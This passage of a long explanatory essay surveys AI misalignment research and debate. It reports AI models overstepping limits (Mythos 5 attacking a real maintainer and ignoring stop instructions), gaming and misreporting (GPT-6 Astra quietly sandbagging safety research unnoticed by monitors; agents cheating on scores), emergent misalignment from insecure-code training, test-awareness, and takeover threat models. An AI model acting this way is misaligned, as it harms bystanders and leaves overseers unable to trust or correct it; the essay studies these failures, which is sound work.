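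The exercise was partly to blame. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had mistakenly set it up with no apparent solution, and thought this had pushed the models towards transgressive ones. The testers also hadn't told the models not to manipulate people, because they had assumed that safety-trained models wouldn't need to be told.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the attack in a simulation. They edited the progress notes the model was working from, adding up to sixteen pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. Even with all sixteen, it continued attacking in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25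 runs.

The researchers call this motivated reasoning. For example, the model often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

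The incident fits the misalignment account better than the idea of a slave revolt. The model wasn't refusing to work or trying to escape, and Järviniemi and colleagues think its reasoning was probably biased towards finishing the task. Anthropic presumably wanted a model that finishes tasks within limits, but seems to have trained one that sometimes puts finishing ahead of those limits. The full misalignment account also predicts aims that outlast any task and lead an AI to seek power for itself. The incident isn't evidence of such aims, because the attack served a task that people had set.

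Deutsch could say that this was an ordinary AI, which he calls a "Totally Obedient Moron", and a matter for ordinary product safety. But neither "totally obedient" nor "moron" quite fits a program that sometimes ignored an instruction to stop and invented people to lobby on its behalf. The case is also a problem for both remedies, teaching a model good values and testing it by asking questions. Developers using either one would hope that a model that gives correct moral answers also behaves well, but this one gave correct answers and still behaved badly.

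Later models did better. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in none. Better training may explain the improvement, but the later Anthropic models also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, and the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from that.

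OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. In 89% of runs, however, it wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so it may behave differently on the real internet. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a similar test that the company ran itself. An earlier model went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in that test and GPT-6 Astra never did, so a developer who ran no other test would think the problem was solved.

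The same model, GPT-6 Astra, behaved in a way that looks more like rebellion. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that it did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the instructions described the work as research into making AI more capable, and about 10% when they described it as safety research. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

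The model resembled a familiar kind of rebel, the worker who disapproves of a project and quietly does it badly, and it had something like reasons of its own. But its doubts concerned the research, whereas Deutsch's slaves revolt against their own servitude. The misalignment account also fits, because the model acted on values its makers hadn't intended and didn't tell them. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward a model for good results, but this doesn't help decide between the two accounts. Both sides would have expected trouble at that stage, because Deutsch thinks a stream of rewards and punishments is deeply harmful to a creative mind, and people who fear misalignment think it can instil the wrong aims.

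OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, and the association doesn't prove that the doubts produced the bad work. Research into the causes of misbehaviour may eventually show which account is more accurate. Until then, the evidence about motives comes mainly from what models do and write, which could be the same for a resentful AI and a misaligned one.

OpenAI said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Letting models refuse openly is one of the few measures that make sense whether an AI would rebel over a grievance or because of unintended aims. An AI with a grievance could state it instead of sabotaging the work, and developers would learn about some unintended aims early. They wouldn't learn about an aim that the AI could serve better by keeping quiet.

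## How far has understanding of AI systems removed known dangers?

Developers can let a model refuse openly without knowing why it might misbehave, but they would need to know why to remove the danger. In 2023, Walker asked Deutsch and Pinker about an estimate that the world had roughly 300 AI researchers for every one working on AGI safety. Deutsch doubted that anyone could start looking for the answer. He compared the problem to starship safety, where nobody can list the hazards of a technology that nobody has chosen yet.

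He meant only AGI in his strict sense. He regarded the safety of existing AI as ordinary engineering, like the safety of driverless cars. The public argues about whether the cars must kill ten or a hundred times fewer people than human drivers do, and engineers then meet the standard. Pinker agreed that safety is mostly part of making a thing work, just as the same team designs a bicycle tyre to hold air and not to burst.

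People can already know something about starship safety. If a ship travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, a one-gram pebble would hit it with the energy of about 100 tons of TNT, whatever engine it used. An engineer could start thinking about shields today but couldn't finish designing one. The comparison with driverless cars has a different weakness, because engineers can only meet a standard for failures they know about. Early in 2025, researchers found a previously unknown failure in ordinary AI.

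### Training on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The retrained model's answers included praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice.

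Betley's group called this *emergent misalignment*. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the group had found it by accident.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts two control experiments that narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did no harm. Training on the same insecure code also seemed to do no harm when the user had asked for it for a good reason, such as teaching a class about security. The assistant's answers were identical to those in the original insecure-code training, so the flawed code alone couldn't be the cause. Betley's group suspected that the model became malicious only when its training answers made most sense as the work of somebody malicious.

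### How OpenAI found a cause

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) first checked that the effect also occurred outside code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and the model became broadly misaligned every time. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the models were asked for quick ways to make money. The model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting, while the original model began with freelance work.

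Wang and colleagues then examined the network's activations, the list of thousands of numbers that each layer produces as the network processes a word. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list. They train a second, simpler network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild each list by adding together a few patterns from a very large stock. Because it can use only a few at a time, many of the patterns end up matching something recognisable, such as sarcasm, and these are called *features*.

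OpenAI's autoencoder had 2.1 million features. The team ran the same test questions through GPT-4o before and after the bad training, and selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen. To find out what a feature represented, they collected the passages of ordinary text that activated it most. One feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, including two German airmen joking about the crowds they had fired on. The team named it the *toxic persona* feature.

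The name is only a guess, because the passages might have something else in common, so the team tested it. When they added the pattern to the original GPT-4o's activations, the model gave malicious answers. Subtracting it from the misaligned models made such answers rarer, and almost eliminated them in the model trained on insecure code. The rise in this one feature also separated every misaligned model in the experiment from every aligned one.

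The resulting explanation is that GPT-4o had learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. Further training on sabotaged code strengthened whatever made sabotage more likely, including the tendency to imitate a villain, who would also praise Nazis and suggest robbing banks. This is a fairly good explanation by Deutsch's standard, because replacing the villain with a careless programmer would still account for the insecure code but not for the bank robbery.

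*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, that narrow training wears away the internal structures behind a model's good behaviour. This may be part of the cause, but erosion of safety training can't be the main one. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version.

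Further training on only 120 examples of secure code reduced the misaligned model's rate of malicious answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing the rate to 0.5%. The feature could also serve as an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still passed every behavioural test. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad.

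Within about four months of the discovery, researchers had identified a cause, a warning sign and a remedy. This is the closest AI research has come to removing a danger by explaining it, although the explanation came after the problem had occurred, whereas physicists ruled out atmospheric ignition in advance.

### Does the explanation hold up?

Some follow-up work in 2026 supports OpenAI's explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. By strengthening single features, they made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination, as the explanation predicts.

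The remedy has proved less reliable. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation, far more than OpenAI had used. The model then behaved well on the usual questions. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, it gave malicious answers ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time.

Mixing good examples with bad ones hid the problem better. A GPT-4o model trained on one part insecure code to four parts ordinary conversation gave malicious answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 22.3% of the time in the Python format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were recipes for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no malicious answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on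 a fishing trip were malicious.

Companies also train models on mixed data, so a few bad examples in a large collection could leave a fault that appears only when someone mentions a particular subject. A developer who tested the model with only the standard questions would release it believing the fault was gone.

Anthropic has used another remedy, *inoculation prompting*. During training, the model gets an instruction that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, so that it doesn't need to become a bad character to produce it. Dubiński and colleagues added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing to data that otherwise led GPT-4.1 to say its name was Hitler in 31% of replies. When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten models they trained gave that name at most 1% of the time. The models still gave it almost every time the instruction was present, and some also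 gave it when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character.

One of Betley's control experiments, which trained models on insecure code for classroom use, had a less clear result than it first seemed. GPT-4.1 trained this way passed the standard test, but it gave malicious answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar note about preparing a class. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

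*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how quickly good examples correct a misaligned model. In its experiments, models also seemed to recover almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the researchers could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. OpenAI's result may not have the same flaw, but this is a good reason to check. Training on insecure code also doesn't misalign every model. In two families of open models, it misaligns only the versions specialised for programming, according to a finding cited in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026).

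Li and colleagues most directly challenge the idea that training on bad data gives a model a general evil persona. For 822 questions, they measured how close the activations each question produced were to those produced by the bad training data, using the model as it was *before* that training. The closer a question was, the more malicious the answer tended to be afterwards. The average correlation between distance and maliciousness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the ranking perfectly. Models that the researchers simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Li and colleagues conclude that the trained models hadn't acquired such a persona, and that the misbehaviour spread outwards from the training data.

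They also found that the internal pattern behind the misbehaviour can differ with the training data. In an Olmo model misaligned by bad medical advice, removing the pattern extracted from that same model cut malicious answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing a pattern extracted from a copy misaligned by insecure code instead raised them to 15.3%. If the same pattern were responsible in both cases, either removal should have reduced the malicious answers.

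The correlation somewhat overstates the strength of the relationship, because Li and colleagues averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 before calculating it. Adding a random fragment of text to the end of a question could also move the score by more than 50 points out of 100, and the same measure of distance failed to predict this effect. Still, their results and those of Dubiński and colleagues both indicate that the misbehaviour depends on the context much more than OpenAI's account suggested.

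Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models may learn "conditional personas", characters that appear only in certain contexts. This fits the evidence, but it's a worse explanation than the original one because it's compatible with almost any result until somebody can predict which contexts will bring out a harmful persona. Li's distance measure is a first attempt to predict this, and it works moderately well.

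Better measurement would help too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) offers 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. These items distinguish a real spread of misbehaviour from two things that look similar: a model giving more of the bad advice it learned, and a model that has simply become less competent.

Researchers therefore partly understand emergent misalignment and can greatly reduce it, but they can't yet promise that a treated model is free of it.

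### From full explanations to useful tools

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had questions that brought it out, and could compare the model before and after brief training. Someone looking for an aim that a model has concealed since early in its training would have none of these advantages.

Interpretability researchers once hoped to cover such cases by explaining everything a network does. Anthropic's team worked for years on breaking networks into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that turn internal activity into text are improving. A year earlier,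 Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had described a similar shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One of these tools is the *natural language autoencoder*, which is built from two copies of the model under study (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The first copy turns activations into a description in English. The second reconstructs the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry much of the information in the original activations.

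Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down, so people who read only its answers and written reasoning would have missed them. But the training rewards descriptions that help the second copy, and a description can do that without accurately reflecting what the model is thinking, so the researchers had to check their findings by other methods. Anthropic now bases some of its model monitors on tools of this kind, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

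Until recently, researchers could learn a lot by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This is their easiest method, but it is becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers therefore increasingly need other methods, which they are still developing.

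Deutsch might say, with some justification, that these teams are settling for an alarm instead of an explanation. Doctors could detect a fever with a thermometer long before anyone knew what caused it. They could use the reading to decide which patients to watch, but not how to cure them. Similarly, an alarm that detects a model planning sabotage lets its operators stop that attempt, but they still don't know whether the next model will do the same. However, alarms can also supply the cases that a later explanation has to account for. OpenAI's team found the toxic persona feature this way, starting from misbehaviour that Betley's group had discovered by accident.

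### What a proof would need

Some researchers want to avoid depending on what goes on inside the network at all. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a method with three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A *specification* says which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* checks a proof that the AI's actions will meet the specification if the world model is correct.

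Suppose an AI controls an insulin pump. The world model is a set of equations for how food and insulin change a patient's blood sugar, with a margin for differences between patients. The specification might require the chance of a dangerously low reading to stay below one in a million a year. The verifier then approves only doses that come with a proof that they meet this limit. Deutsch should not object to this probability, because it would come from an explanation of how the body handles sugar.

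Engineers have proved properties of ordinary software for decades. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, though seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of code. This understanding removed a known danger. In a later test for the American military, hackers who already controlled the camera software on an unmanned helicopter couldn't reach its flight controls, because seL4 kept the two apart.

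But the proof assumed that the processor worked as its manual described. In 2018 researchers revealed Meltdown, a flaw that let programs on many Intel chips read memory they should not have been able to access, however good the operating system's code was. Ord and colleagues warn about this kind of failure, in which a mathematically sound argument relies on a wrong model of the world.

Since 2024, AI has made proofs easier to produce. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs that a computer could check. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, and on 27% in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. Most of these programs are small, and someone still has to make sure the specification is right. If the specification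 for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it.

Proofs about neural networks lag far behind. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved minimum accuracy levels for tiny networks that pick the largest of a few numbers. It found that a short proof needed some understanding of how the network worked, so proof doesn't entirely remove the need for interpretability. Without that understanding, the prover has to do something like check every input in turn, and there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-word prompts from a vocabulary of 100,000 words.

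The British research agency ARIA committed £59 million to a programme that Dalrymple led, aimed at systems such as electricity grids, for which engineers already have good equations. A general assistant is much harder because nobody has equations for how a paragraph of advice will affect its reader, or a mathematical definition of manipulation.

### What Rice's theorem forbids

People sometimes object that mathematics rules out removing dangers by understanding AI systems. In the early 1950s the American mathematician Henry Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

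No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever print a secret launch code. If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any program P ever finishes. We would write a new program that runs P silently and prints the code if P finishes, then check whether the new program ever prints the code. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide whether every possible P finishes.

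The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that only prints "hello" will clearly never print the launch code. The theorem also allows for a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". An operator who runs only programs the checker passes will reject some harmless programs, but won't run a dangerous one. Programmers can then write their software so that the checker can verify it, as the seL4 team did.

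The theorem also does not apply to a single run of a neural network, because the network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. The obstacle in that case is the number of possible inputs. The theorem becomes relevant when a model can write programs and keep notes with no fixed limit on how long it runs.

Deutsch similarly claims that nobody can prove from an AGI's initial state what it will never think, and he may be right. Dalrymple and colleagues don't need such a proof, because the verifier in their scheme checks what the AI proposes to do. The AI controlling the insulin pump could think anything, provided that it could act only through doses the verifier had approved. But the AI could then do very little else. A company that sells an assistant able to send emails, write software and run experiments would have to give up much of what its customers pay for.

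### Do explanations carry over to stronger models?

An explanation of today's models is much more valuable if it also holds for the next ones. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this for faults like emergent misalignment. Using 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of fault, such as deception and flattery, they tried to predict whether training a given model on given data would make a given fault noticeably worse. They developed their method on the 12 weaker models, then tested it on the five stronger ones with training data they hadn't used in development.

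Leading AIs did about as well as chance when simply asked to forecast whether a fault would appear. In a test where half the cases had led to a fault, Claude Fable 5 was right 51% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48.8%. The researchers' own method was right 69.7% of the time. In this method, an AI auditor reads the training data and rates how strongly and how broadly the data push a model towards misbehaviour. A simple formula then combines these ratings with how common the fault is and how prone the model already was to it.

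By another measure of accuracy, the method did as well on the stronger models as it did when the researchers divided the models at random, which is encouraging. But the step up in ability was small. The stronger group included GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, and no model nearly as capable as the best of late 2026. The method was also wrong about three times in ten, and it predicted answers to multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used it to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. They didn't test reinforcement learning, the training stage in which GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance grew.

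An explanation should carry over to a stronger model if it depends on something that model still has. Companies still begin by training on huge amounts of human writing, so future models will probably learn to imitate villains too, and OpenAI's explanation should at least partly apply to them. Other methods become less reliable as models improve because they depend on a weakness in the model. Reading a model's written reasoning works well only while the model needs to write it, and behavioural tests work well only while the model can't tell it is being tested.

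The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State shows how a sound theory can fail when it omits something that used to be negligible. The bridge's designers understood how a bridge carries weight and resists a steady wind, and they used that understanding to build a lighter, more flexible deck than anyone had tried at such a length. Their calculations of weight and steady wind were correct, but they left out twisting in the wind because it had hardly mattered in heavier bridges. In 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a moderate wind twisted the deck until it fell. The ability to recognise a test and adjust behaviour was also negligible in the AI models of a few years ago.

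Hubinger has a similar worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, he was very worried about future models, even though he called most current language models pretty well aligned. He wrote that, if forced to choose, he would probably pick the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection over those of an average person.

If Deutsch is right that an AGI will need a completely different kind of program, even less of this research will carry over to it. But companies are making the present kind of program stronger, and it has already produced a serious surprise. The four-month delay between the discovery of emergent misalignment and OpenAI's explanation did no harm, because the misaligned GPT-4o could do little except write unpleasant answers for the people studying it. Researchers might have less time with a model that could break into the computers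 it was running on.

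## Could the missing knowledge arrive in time?

Betley's group found emergent misalignment by accident, OpenAI proposed an explanation, and other researchers found faults in that explanation. Popper thought all knowledge grows this way, through proposed explanations and criticism, but people have to survive their mistakes to learn from them. Popper spoke of letting our theories die in our place. Deutsch has wondered whether all of morality follows from the single rule of not destroying the means of correcting errors, which a catastrophe in the sense used here would destroy.

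### The first-try argument

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is heading for an error of that kind. The central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has roughly four premises:

1. If AI keeps improving, some system will eventually be able to overpower humanity.
2. Before then, people can survive an AI with the wrong aims and correct it. Afterwards they can't.
3. An AI that is able to win may behave differently from weaker ones, so methods that worked on those may fail on it.
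4. Nobody understands these systems well enough to work out beforehand which methods will fail.

They conclude that the first AI able to overpower humanity must already have the right aims, and that with present methods it almost certainly won't. They compare this AI to a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't reach after launch. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software used pounds of force where another's expected newtons, a fault that would have been easy to fix before launch.

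The AI that wants only to prove theorems shows why the third premise is plausible. It cooperates as long as its chance of disabling the off switch is below 90%, so its operators can learn very little from years of good behaviour about what it will do when the chance reaches 95%.

Yudkowsky made a shorter version of the argument in 2022, and Christiano replied that it treated two claims as one. He agreed that people must get the first really dangerous system right on the first try, but argued that they can learn how from the failures of weaker ones. Surgeons face a similar problem. Christiaan Barnard learned most, but not all, of what he needed by transplanting hearts in dozens of dogs before he operated on a person in 1967. The new heart worked, but the patient died of pneumonia after 18 days because the drugs that stopped his body rejecting the heart had also weakened his defences.

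So far, failures in AI have mostly come early enough for people to learn from them. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and GPT-6 Astra quietly did poor work on safety research, but both were too weak to threaten humanity. The method in *Alignment Forecasting* also carried over from weaker models to somewhat stronger ones. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is the sort of change described in the third premise.

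Suppose a new kind of AI has 100 serious faults, and each generation of models reveals 70% of those that remain, which engineers then fix. About nine faults are left after two generations, and after five there is about a one-in-five chance that any are left. But if five of the 100 appear only in an AI strong enough to defeat humanity, those five will remain however many weaker generations people study. Christiano's reply therefore works best if progress is slow enough to allow many rounds of correction, while Yudkowsky and Soares need only a few faults that stay hidden until an AI is that strong.

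### Do experiments set a speed limit?

Deutsch and Pinker doubt that AI could suddenly surpass people. In the conversation Walker hosted, Pinker said that nobody can deduce all knowledge from the positions of the universe's particles. People have to investigate the world, which limits how fast they can learn, as when doctors run a trial to see whether a treatment works. Deutsch agreed, and called runaway progress one of the least plausible parts of the doom scenario. He thought people believed in it because they imagined an AI improving its own hardware. But that would require experiments, he said, which can't be instantaneous "no matter how fast it thinks".

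Pinker repeated the point in his 2026 letter, writing that intelligence is limited by knowledge that comes only from observation and experiment. Alexander replied that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last. This is a good answer to Pinker's doubts about the concept of intelligence, but it doesn't address his point about experiments.

Waiting for experimental results does limit how much faster thinking can speed up research. If a project consists of six months' thinking and six months' waiting, infinitely fast thinking only doubles its speed. But waiting times vary enormously. A trial to find out whether a drug prevents deaths over five years takes five years, while an experiment on a small neural network can finish in minutes. An AI company can also improve its models without new hardware by finding better ways to train them on the chips it has. Better researchers may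 need fewer experiments, too.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best public evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

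Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times. On Anthropic's combined index of test scores, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

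Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

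Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the estimate to work out how much experiments are holding research back. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same power. If the two used to contribute equally, and only the methods now improve faster, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

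rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because researchers make the easy discoveries first. This is close to what Anthropic's staff informally report, which is that AI multiplies their work about twelvefold.

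If Cotra is right, Deutsch and Pinker have identified a powerful constraint, since ten times as much labour is producing only about twice as much progress. But in this model the constraint slows progress without stopping it. A hundredfold increase in labour would still make discoveries come ten times as fast, before allowing for their growing difficulty. The rate of discovery would have a firm limit only if each discovery needed a fixed amount of experimenting that more thought could not reduce. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

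### Getting more from each experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether good judgement can reduce the amount of experimenting needed. It set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, ran the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours. The standard for each problem was the best attempt by 24 human experts, who couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments.

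Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it could reach the score that took the expert 40 hours in about 17. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Progress looks less dramatic if we ignore computing time and judge the models only by their final scores. By that measure, performance doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The problems were also unusually convenient, because each came with a reliable score that usually took less than ten minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0 on four of them, its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. This is what one would expect, though with only four problems the fall could be due to chance. The human experts were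 also better at telling a real improvement from a lucky run.

The result most relevant to Deutsch and Pinker may come from a side experiment, in which models predicted the outcomes of experiments that other participants had run. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment, as Bethe showed when he worked out that the air wouldn't burn. The models had closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030.

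### Where no experiment is needed

Mathematicians can make discoveries without experimenting on the world. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. This proof and the solution of Navier–Stokes show that Pinker was wrong if he meant that all knowledge requires observation. Mathematics suits Popper's method especially well because a computer can check every step of a proof, so an AI can make thousands of mistakes in an afternoon and correct them without hurting anyone.

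Some of AI safety is mathematics, but finding out what a particular network aims at requires investigating that network. The most important test is whether an AI able to overpower humanity would do so, and nobody can run that test safely. By contrast, researchers trying to make a model better at programming can find out the same day whether they have succeeded. So if knowledge requires experiments, that limit may slow safety research more than it slows research into making AI more powerful. Deutsch and Pinker offer the limit as a reason not to expect runaway AI, but it is at least as good a reason to expect that the knowledge needed to control AI will arrive late.

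### 2027 or 2040?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes regular forecasts of when AI will outdo experts. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had hardly changed. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them much earlier, mainly because of METR's assessment. It forecasts a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, and defines this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI.

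Others made forecasts in the same month. Patel (2026) hosted Kokotajlo and a more sceptical researcher, Ege Erdil, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Christiano gave his forecast in another interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Patel gives his own view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), and Mowshowitz (2026) comments on several of these sources in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

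| Who | Forecast, assuming nobody deliberately slows down |
|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028 |
| Christiano | One-in-three chance within a year of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not |
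| Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 |
| Erdil | About 20% chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert; full automation around 2040 |

These are forecasts about the growth of knowledge, which Popper said nobody could make, and the AI Futures Project's record over three months gives him some support. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. AI sped up progress more than they expected, so anyone who had dismissed them as alarmists would have been even less accurate. The new forecasts could also be wrong. They depend heavily on one estimate, and most of the evidence for it is secret. If the true speed-up is nearer 1.1 than 2, much of the revision was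 a mistake.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. He and Erdil agreed that this isn't hugely different from 20%, and that a plan is needed either way. So even a forecaster whose median is 2040 can think there is a 20% chance that about two years remain. Whether that is enough time can't be judged from these dates alone, because it also depends on how long the safety research will take, and nobody has a comparable trend for that.

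### Can AI do the safety research?

Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He said the hope is that AI systems will work out how to do it during the intelligence explosion.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents could help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five AI agents ten known faults to reduce in small open models, including deception, flattery and making things up. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents reduced all ten faults. Their leading methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods the researchers selected for further trials worked on models up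 to 4.7 times as large.

The team also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150. But an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, and starting the agents off with human ideas didn't improve their results.

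Automated monitors caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, and others hid their use of forbidden data. The share is small, and the team excluded those runs, but the tasks were designed to make cheating easy to detect.

Agents did well here because somebody had already decided what to measure. Judging an untested proposal is harder. *TASTE* (Baig et al., 2026) tested this kind of judgement and found that models judged safety proposals worse than people did.

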